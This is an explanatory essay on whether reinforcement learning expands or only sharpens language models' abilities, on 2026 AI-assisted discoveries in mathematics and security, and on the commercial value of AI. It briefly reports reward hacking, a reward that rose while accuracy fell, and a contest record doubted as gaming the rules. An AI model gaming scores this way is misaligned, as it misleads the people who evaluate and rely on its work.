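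*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to test whether reinforcement learning has expanded the set of problems a model can solve. If the trained model does better than the base model on one attempt but no better on many, training has mostly shifted probability among solutions the base model could already produce, which is what people mean by "sharpening". If the trained model can solve problems that the base model failed with the same large number of attempts, training has expanded the set. The paper also gives a reason to expect sharpening. The problems that most need a new method are those with no successful attempts, and the model learns nothing from them.

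Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from training runs on one or a few processors, in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The book also reports that a ranking based on 36 test questions changed when the test grew to 500. No single small comparison can therefore settle the question, and the case for sharpening rests on the pattern across many models and tests.

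Counting correct answers can also mislead when k is large, because some may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and about a 23% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the answers by hand to guard against this. Luck is a less likely explanation for their programming results, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

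### Evidence that training can reach new solutions

Other researchers have found cases where the base model doesn't catch up. In ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, researchers trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide mixture of maths, code and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model could solve some tasks that the starting model failed however many times it tried. This is direct evidence that long training can extend what a model is able to solve. But the starting model had already learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so it hadn't learned only from human data.

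A cleaner experiment in the same year, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used invented rules for transforming strings of letters. The model first learned each rule separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two rules then taught it to combine pairs it hadn't practised and to apply longer chains than any in its training. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. Abreu and colleagues had found that a model trained by imitation struggled with this kind of combination, so trial and error may teach something that imitation teaches badly. However, the invented rules made it clear what the model knew beforehand, which is harder to establish in real subjects.

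The two sets of results may not conflict. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and a base model gets each right 20% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 390,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a test that allows 256. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 43% of the time. Training only sharpened steps the base model could already do, but the trained model now produces a full solution that nobody would have seen from the base model.

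*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested when each result occurs, using artificial problems so that the researchers controlled everything the model had seen. Reinforcement learning added ability that still showed at 128 attempts per problem only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult for the model but not out of reach. This would explain why standard training on a fixed set of maths problems often only sharpens existing abilities. Many of the problems are already within the model's range, and the model never solves the rest.

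Developers can therefore try to bring harder problems within a model's reach. They can order problems from easy to hard, so that success on one level makes success on the next possible, or give hints at first. Verma reports that reinforcement learning on bugs in whole software projects became stable but taught a 14-billion-parameter model little, and Verma turned to training it on a stronger model's output instead. For a weak model, imitating a better one may be the quickest way to get to where trial and error begins to work.

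### What the training changes in an answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared the base model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in an answer with the trained model's. They then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. This combination scored 18.4% on the AIME problems, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one, so the substitutions recovered about 90% of the gain from training.

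Training can matter even when it changes few tokens, because an early token can change everything that follows. The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's, even though the base model wrote almost all of each one. On one problem, the base model counted some solutions twice because two groups of them overlapped, but in the mixed answer it went back and checked for an overlap.

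The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%. The base model clearly already had the ability behind this part of the gain. The later substitutions added another 5.2 percentage points. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which often precede a correction, didn't reproduce that part of the gain. Making the base model use its own most likely word at the same places recovered only 1.5 of those points. So the gain depended on which words the trained model chose, as well as where it chose them.

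The researchers also tested sharpening directly, with a method that raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, much as a low temperature does for single words. On MATH-500 this raised the score from 71.1% to about 73.5%, far short of the trained model's 84.4%. On the AIME problems it gave no consistent gain. Part of the failure was technical, since the method nearly doubled the share of long answers that never reached a conclusion. But there is also reason to expect it to fall short, because it favors answers that were already likely rather than the correct ones a checker would favor, and on hard problems the likely answer is often wrong.

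For the second kind of sharpening, suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, with the same kind of penalty β for moving away from the base model as in training on human ratings. The best possible result multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 1,000, a 1% chance of success becomes 91%, a one-in-a-million chance becomes only 0.1%, and a chance of exactly zero stays zero.

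The claim that a base model could already solve a problem is informative only if it specifies how many attempts the model gets. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. If any probability above zero counted as being able to solve a problem, the base model could already write every proof that will ever exist, and so could a program that types random characters.

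By that standard, these results are mixed. With 16 attempts per AIME problem, the base model solved 30% and the trained model 40%, so the base model hadn't caught up. (Comparing equal numbers of attempts somewhat favors the trained model, because each of its attempts was twice as long.) With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4%, but the mixture solved 67.5%. The trained model had lost some useful variety that the base model still had, as in the sharpening account. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. Gaining accuracy therefore doesn't require losing this variety, though the mixture takes more compute because it has to run both models for every token.

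All these experiments used fairly short training runs and models that are small by current standards. A company such as Cursor, which used more computation after pre-training than during it, may get different results. The size of the training run is also likely to matter a great deal for problems that nobody has ever solved, which are a much harder test than exams.

### Does it matter to someone with one attempt?

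For most users the dispute is almost irrelevant. Someone who asks a model to reconcile two spreadsheets wants the first answer to be right. In the invented case above, training raised the model's success rate on one attempt from 4% to 30%. That gain would matter more to this user than the base model's ability to solve more problems in 256 tries.

A user who samples 256 answers from a model still has to find a correct one. At a 1% success rate, 256 attempts contain about two or three correct answers and more than 250 wrong ones. Taking a vote won't help if many of the wrong answers share a mistake. Pass@256 is therefore useful to someone who can check answers reliably and with little effort, while pass@1 is the better measure for everyone else.

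Reliability matters even more when an agent must complete many steps. If training raises the chance of success at each of ten steps from 90% to 99%, the chance of finishing the whole job rises from about 35% to about 90%. A user who needs the whole job done would say the model has gained a new ability, even though someone who measured only the separate steps might call the change sharpening.

A model should probably count as having an ability when a success costs less, on average, than it is worth. Suppose each attempt costs one cent and checking is free. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $1 on average, so the model already has the ability for any problem worth more than that. If it succeeds one time in a million, a success costs $10,000. Training that raises this rate to 10% lowers the cost to ten cents. On this view, the same training can create a new ability for a student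 with a homework problem but only save money for a drug company that would have paid the $10,000.

Sharpening is a particular concern for researchers looking for a new proof or a better algorithm, who need only one success and often have a way to check for it. If training removes the rare approach that would have worked, more attempts won't recover it, and higher accuracy on ordinary problems doesn't make up for the loss. These researchers might do better with a model that has had less of this training, or with several different models.

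### Robots and tasks that people can't demonstrate

In robotics, human data can be missing altogether. Researchers usually teach a robot by having an operator control it remotely and training a network to imitate the operator's movements, which requires an operator who can do the task.

Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, chose three robot tasks at which skilled operators using virtual-reality controllers succeeded at most once in ten tries at each. One robot had to carry a plate of eight round tomatoes with two grippers without spilling any. Another had to pass a marker from one gripper to the other, stand it upright on a table and let go without knocking it over. The third had to pour wine into a glass held by a robotic hand.

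The operators could see what went wrong, such as the plate tilting too far or the gripper pulling away too fast, even when they couldn't avoid it. Song and colleagues had an AI coding agent write short programs, called guardrails, that adjust commands likely to cause such a failure before they reach the robot. After each round of attempts, the agent studied the recordings and revised its program. In the marker task, removing a delay in the controls led to a new problem. In nine of the next ten attempts, the robot stood the marker up but toppled it during release. The agent then made the robot hold still while its fingers opened and withdraw straight up afterward. With the best guardrails, the operators succeeded in 70% to 90% of tries.

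The researchers then trained networks to imitate the recorded movements. With the guardrails still running, the robots succeeded on their own in 70% of tries with the tomatoes and 60% on each of the other two tasks. Training on both failed and successful attempts worked better than training on successes alone.

The robot's network learned by imitation, so the method isn't reinforcement learning. The trial and error happened outside the network, in the revisions to the guardrails. The robots did better than any unaided person at the controls, but no better than the assisted operators whose movements they copied. The improvement came from people's ability to recognise a failure, together with a program that could act on it. The tasks are hard mainly because of the remote controls. Most adults can carry a plate of tomatoes across a room, so the results show a way to work around missing demonstrations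 rather than a physical skill that people lack.

### Where success is hard to check

Much valuable work, such as writing an essay, planning a diplomatic strategy or choosing a research question, produces results that no program can check. Developers can train on human ratings instead, but raters will mark down good ideas they don't understand. Developers can also use another model as the judge, but then that model has to be able to recognize good work. Even an automatic score can mislead when it measures something slightly different from what people want. Verma describes a reward that rose for 1,302 training steps while the model's accuracy fell.

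Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of measurements, such as profit, sales, exam results and energy use. But most of these arrive late and depend on many things besides the AI's decision. Suppose one piece of advice from an AI raises a shop's annual profit by 2%, while profits ordinarily go up or down by about 20% from year to year for unrelated reasons. The AI would need a year's results from about 400 shops to estimate the average effect of that one piece of advice to within about one percentage point.

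## Have AI systems produced results that no person had?

In early 2025, "no" was a reasonable answer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been asking why models that had memorised nearly everything people know hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person with that much knowledge would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) repeated the question in February and reported that Patel had received no good answers.

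Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, offered an explanation in an essay that March. According to a summary on Slashdot, he thought models were only filling gaps between known facts, which he called "manifold filling". He expected them to become obedient students rather than geniuses, because he thought a breakthrough requires doubting the textbooks and asking an unexpected question. He was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had written that AI might fit a century of scientific progress into five to ten years.

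Patel's question is now out of date, at least in mathematics. Wolf's objection is harder to settle because it concerns both where a result comes from and whether it is new.

### Rediscoveries

In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point, although the problems already had known answers. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone then began trying them on open problems.

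Many people have tried AI models on the hundreds of problems left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on it went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, but nobody had updated the list. Models proved very good at finding such cases. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that solved Erdős problem 1089, though the paper's author hadn't known it.

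That is useful, but somebody already had the result. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland also told the magazine that solving most Erdős problems need not have wider consequences. Better evidence would be an AI system solving a problem that many people had tried to solve and whose answer was not in any earlier paper.

### Two conjectures that were false

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four such partners, which makes about 2n pairs. A spacing of one-fifth of a unit is better, because points three steps across and four steps up from each other are also exactly one unit apart. Each point away from the edge then has twelve partners, which makes about 6n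 pairs. Erdős knew that finer grids eventually beat any fixed multiple of n, but he conjectured that, as n grows, the number of pairs in any arrangement eventually stays below n^1.01, n^1.001 and every other power of n with a fixed exponent above 1.

The model's proof showed that, for larger and larger n, some arrangements exceed one of those fixed powers, which is what a disproof requires. People had chosen the problem, and nine outside mathematicians checked the argument, as The Decoder reported. The mathematician Noga Alon, quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, called the problem "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the disproof as an example of a significant contribution that AI made autonomously. The model can't have got the answer by repeating Erdős, because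 he had conjectured the opposite.

The second case is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps made of polynomials. One such map takes the pair (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² from the second number undoes it. The Jacobian is a formula for how much a map stretches space around each point, and for this map it equals 1 everywhere. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a non-zero Jacobian means the map can be undone in a small region around each point. The conjecture is that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

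In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude Fable had found a map in three variables that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. The same map disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, since any extra variables can be left unchanged, but it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case. The model produced the formula, though the question came from people. The formula is easy to check. Algebra software can compute the Jacobian, and then one only needs to find two different points that the map sends to the same place.

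The mathematician Terence Tao remarked that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A map in three variables with no term above the third degree has 60 coefficients. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 4 × 10^28 maps to try, and the counterexample may not be among them. The model must therefore have had some way to narrow the search.

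### A faster algorithm and a broken signature

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver is given a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and must decide whether some assignment of values meets them all. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps for n variables, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Over several decades, researchers had reduced this to roughly 1.3^n, which is under 10^12 for 100 variables. The hypothesis is that this progress has a limit, because the exponent must always grow in proportion to n. Computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems are also hard.

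In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted the hypothesis by finding algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its refutation ten days later with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People could evidently understand and improve the idea quickly once they had it, though the experts who relied on the hypothesis had not found it.

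The fourth case comes from cryptography. HAWK was a method for signing digital documents, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American government standard, and experts had examined it for two years. In July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher for 60 hours, had found an attack that in effect halved the strength of HAWK's keys. If breaking a key had taken 2^128 steps, it would now take 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

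The researcher chose the target and kept the model working on it. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt from Anthropic's cryptography work that told the model, "again", not to look for "low hanging fruit", and puts the cost at $100,000 in tokens. The best evidence that the attack is real is that HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to dispute it, withdrew the scheme the next day. HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack broke no existing signatures.

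### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the places where a certain function equals zero follow a simple pattern. If so, the number of primes below any number stays very close to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he found with Claude.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement matches what Riemann meant, and that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement. They also ran the proof through several independent checking programs. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false argument, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

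The division of labour differed from the earlier cases. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted an OpenAI release in October, in which most results came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of expert work with Claude. The Riemann proof is therefore very strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

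On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. If Masullo's argument can be repaired, a person may have had a proof first, or nearly first. But nobody had anything like Alpöge's argument, which would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out.

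### How often the models fail

Famous successes are little evidence of a method's reliability if nobody reports the failures. On 1 August OpenAI announced that an early version of its model Astra had made major progress on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that the tokens to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, and that people then wrote the papers with the model's help. Willison took this to be the price per problem, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures the company tried. At that time AI had solved 3 of the 50 open problems in a public test run by Epoch AI.

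OpenAI disclosed more about its next release, on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total including failures is about $1,000 to $11,000 per published result.

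A success rate of 9% would be useless in bookkeeping but can be extraordinary in research, if someone can separate the successes from the failures. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Experts have to read the rest, which takes far longer than producing them. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes how thirty mathematicians met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade AI answers to just ten problems. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of the four AI systems.

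### Is discovery speeding up?

A long list of AI results doesn't prove that people and machines together are discovering more, because some of those results might have appeared anyway. Public records that began before these models existed are a better guide. Some of the best cover software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), because the maintainers of large projects publish the flaws they fix. Two such projects are cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

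| Software | Vulnerabilities in all of 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown | Of the 2026 total, credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

At that pace, cURL would publish about 75 vulnerabilities in 2026. That is eight times its total for the year before, and OpenSSL would publish about eleven times its own total for that year. In both projects, AI is credited with more than half of the increase. Its role at Microsoft is much less clear, since only 1.3% of the 2026 flaws carry any mention of AI. Many of the new discoveries are minor. cURL rated 12 of its 15 AI-credited flaws as low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much less, although attacks often come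 long after a flaw becomes public.

Progress in making programs faster looks different. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model to a set score in the least time. By August, AI had contributed five improvements, a fairly small share of the progress, and records were not clearly falling faster. The chess program Stockfish gained about 50 rating points a year from 2013 to 2026, with no sign of speeding up, and only one of its accepted changes credits a language model. In 2024, people set the current record for how slowly the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices grows with their size.

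AI companies may be making faster progress in private, since a more efficient training method is worth more to a company if its rivals don't have it. In 2025, Google DeepMind did disclose that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one part of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

The same kind of evidence pointed to a modest acceleration in mathematics by August. AI had helped to resolve three problems on well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. New preprints in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, although the number of papers doesn't measure the number of discoveries.

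*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that, as of December, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and over 60 times the average rate for those years. The previous record for a single year was four.

The August and December figures don't contradict each other. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI's October results and the Riemann proof all came between the two dates. The August evidence also consists of many separate records, each checked for a change in the rate of progress around January 2026, while djbinder counted resolutions of famous problems. Counting only famous problems keeps obscure puzzles from inflating the total, but companies seeking publicity have good reason to target the problems that papers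 mention most. Because djbinder counted only mathematics, the December figure can't show whether progress on faster programs has sped up.

### Why checking matters, and why it isn't enough

Most of these discoveries are easy to check. A security researcher can run an attack and see whether the program crashes, and anyone with algebra software can test the Jacobian counterexample. This makes it easier to train a model by trial and error and to sort its successes from its failures.

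Automatic checkers still take human work to build. Epoch AI chose the open problems in its test so that a program can check any proposed answer, and reports that its main cost is mathematicians' work on the problems and checkers. Using Lean to check the Riemann proof was practical partly because volunteers had spent years building Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

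Results in biology can be slow to check. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. Learning what the enzymes do still requires laboratory work, and in early October nobody knew.

Easy checking doesn't explain everything, though. A nanoGPT record is as easy to check as any vulnerability, but AI has not clearly sped up progress on those records. Perhaps people spend much more on searching for security flaws. Or perhaps hundreds of contestants had already found most of the improvements within reach, while few people had looked closely at old code in OpenSSL. A trick can also earn a good automatic score. One AI-assisted record in a similar contest, for training an image classifier, remains unrecognised amid doubts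 about whether it followed the spirit of the rules.

### Do these results only recombine human ideas?

Wolf's "manifold filling" can mean several things. In the weakest sense, it means deriving a result from mathematics that people had already written down. Alpöge's proof fits this description, since his library relies directly only on Mathlib, but so does every theorem that people have proved from known results. Andrew Wiles, for example, proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s using a link between two existing subjects that other mathematicians had conjectured decades earlier.

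Mathematicians' reactions to the October release count against the more interesting claim that models combine only ideas that experts would already connect. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes one from Roman Sauer, who begins by saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of his favourites is to replace one geometric object with another from a different field. He recognised this trick in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer had invented the trick, but he was still stunned by where the model had used it.

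Other reactions were similar. Tim Santens wrote that one of the results had seemed "complete science fiction". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, saw "clever new ideas" in the papers but knew of no direct practical use for any of them. The hosts of Proofs and Prompts had asked for these first impressions as a record of "gut feeling", and people who are stunned may be more likely to write in. Still, few people are better placed than Sauer to judge the use of his own method.

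The October release and djbinder's count both suggest that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples, contrary to what sceptics sometimes say. A machine might reach a counterexample by searching widely without understanding much. Leech and colleagues classified 21% of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release as counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned open problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced in the past decade.

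The last version of the claim is that models haven't created new concepts that reorganise a subject. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March interview in which Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between two unconnected areas. A proof now exists, but nobody can yet say which of the two it contains, because Williams notes that it is too long and rough for anyone to judge its new ideas. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics.

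Even if all these results only recombine existing knowledge, they are new, and combining what different people know is one way for a machine to outdo everyone it learned from. But these discoveries don't show that imitation alone is enough, because the companies' strongest models have also gone through extensive trial-and-error training, and many of the discoveries involved repeated attempts and automatic checks.

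### Who had the idea first

Several of the year's biggest results led to disputes over credit, and some of these disputes affect whether the result was new. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted his own progress with Alpöge only hours earlier, based on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. People were therefore already close to an answer, and the AI result may have come only months before a human-led one.

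In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that Yang–Mills theory, the basic theory behind the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Their criticism is evidence that the proof recombined existing ideas, but not that anyone had the proof before, because the committee would have objected if an earlier paper had contained it.

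Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that the discovery of the CRISPR-like enzymes was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

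If both accounts are accurate, Claude found the enzymes independently, but a person had already found them. The work would still be impressive evidence of ability, since the agents took less than a day. The case also shows why claims of novelty are hard to confirm in general, since researchers can search published papers for an earlier version of a result but can't search other people's unpublished notes.

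### Who asks the questions

In all four detailed cases, people had supplied the question or target. Erdős had asked about the points, and other mathematicians had asked about the polynomial maps. Computer scientists had proposed the hypothesis about 3-SAT, and HAWK was a candidate in a competition to find new standards. In October OpenAI gave its model a list of about 4,000 existing problems. Posing an open problem well takes a good deal of human work, since someone has to notice a gap, state it precisely and persuade others that it matters.

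Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026) that judging a paper should involve subtracting everything standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. People would then get credit mainly for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or reformulation, creating concepts and organising a theory. This is a rule for judging human work rather than a claim about what AI can never do. If models learn to choose good problems, the rule would subtract that as well.

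In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes one of his best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. Most of the creative work went into those preliminaries. A system that is very good at proving stated theorems could have proved this one immediately, but only after someone had thought of the ideas needed to state it.

Models do generate smaller questions of their own. A long proof depends on intermediate claims, and whoever writes it has to guess which are true and useful. Alpöge can't have formulated all the claims in 17 million lines of code by hand, so Claude presumably came up with most of them. This is a form of posing questions, but the main theorem is a guide to which ones are worth asking, and someone starting a new field has no such guide.

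The enzyme search came closer to an open question, but Mestre questioned how much people guided it, so it is a poor test. The research proposals that lost their early advantage once people carried them out came from a much older model, so they provide little evidence about today's models.

A proof is right or wrong on the day it appears, but mathematicians usually need years to learn whether a question was a good one, because they judge it by the work that follows. They had 80 years to judge Erdős's question about points on a plane. The models that produced these results have existed for only months, so mathematicians may not have noticed if one of them has already produced a question as good as that.

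## Does the commercial value of AI lie in routine work or in new results?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so anyone can use either company's method for solving 3-SAT without paying for it. A discovery can be worth a lot to the world and still earn its discoverer nothing. Revenue is therefore good evidence of what customers will pay for, but poor evidence of what AI's discoveries are worth.

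### What AI companies sell

The best public figures are Anthropic's, which it had to disclose in October 2026 before it could sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue and no plan to sell ads* (Rijo, 2026) gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Sacra, an investment-research firm, puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion in its profile *Anthropic*. About 79% of this came from metered use, priced by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and 21% from subscriptions.

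AI companies charge the same rate whether or not an answer is new, so their revenue must include some from research, such as a drug company's search for promising molecules. But Sacra notes that Anthropic has no separately disclosed, commercially significant revenue from science. Much of its growth came from programming, and most commercial programming applies known methods to one firm's software. In February, Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reported that the coding agent Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year, out of $14 billion for the whole company. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* also credited later growth to businesses' demand for coding.

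Employers spend much less on Claude for office workers who don't write code, averaging under $75 a month per worker (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If an employee costs $37.50 an hour, Claude has to save only two hours of their time a month to cover that.

OpenAI has more of a consumer business. Sacra estimates that over a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and reports that OpenAI has begun testing ads in the free version and one of the cheaper paid versions. Advertisers pay for users' attention, and a chatbot can hold that attention without producing new results.

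All these figures describe the past. A new drug often takes ten years or more to reach patients, so one that a model found in 2026 would have earned almost nothing yet.

### Erdil and Barnett's arithmetic

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that ordinary work will remain the larger source of value even once AI can do research. They start with American labour productivity (output per hour worked), which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of this growth came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain.

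The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits private research and development with 0.2 of those 0.8 points. Erdil and Barnett credit public research with another 0.2, because a study they cite found that it has unusually large benefits for its size. Research therefore accounts for about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20%. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the remaining productivity growth to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. An AI model that only imitates good workers can help spread existing knowledge, as the customer-support assistant did.

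Labour is also a much bigger market for AI than research. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, 1% more labour raises American output by about 0.6%, about five times the effect of 1% more research. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. AI companies have captured very little of this spending. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter of 2026 these payments were less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses.

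Another disadvantage of research as a business is that most of its benefits go to other people. Suppose a firm spends $10 million developing a better way to dye cloth, which saves the industry $50 million. If rivals copy it quickly, the firm might keep only $5 million of the savings, and so lose money on research that was well worth doing. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI companies will earn more from agents that can browse the web and operate office software than from brilliant reasoners that help a few scientists.

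They also expected AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The rest involve work such as preparing tissue samples and directing studies. Events in 2026 only partly fit this prediction. Models helped settle famous mathematics problems while still falling short of Epoch's standard for its own office tasks. But mathematics needs no laboratory and makes up a tiny part of research spending.

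### The case for science

Erdil and Barnett were answering the heads of three AI companies. By their account, Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" lists five ways AI could benefit people, three of which are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". Sam Altman of OpenAI compared AI to the transistor, which ended up in every part of the economy, but expected AI's effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else".

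These are mostly claims about what would be good for the world. They could all be true even if AI companies earned nearly all their revenue from routine work like processing invoices and fixing software. Suppose a cure reaches a million people who would each have paid up to $100,000 for it, and its maker charges $20,000. The maker takes in $20 billion, but the patients gain another $80 billion in value that no company records as revenue. When the patent expires and the price drops to $1,000, the patients get nearly all of the value. Growth statistics also leave out much of a cure's benefit, because they don't count extra years of life.

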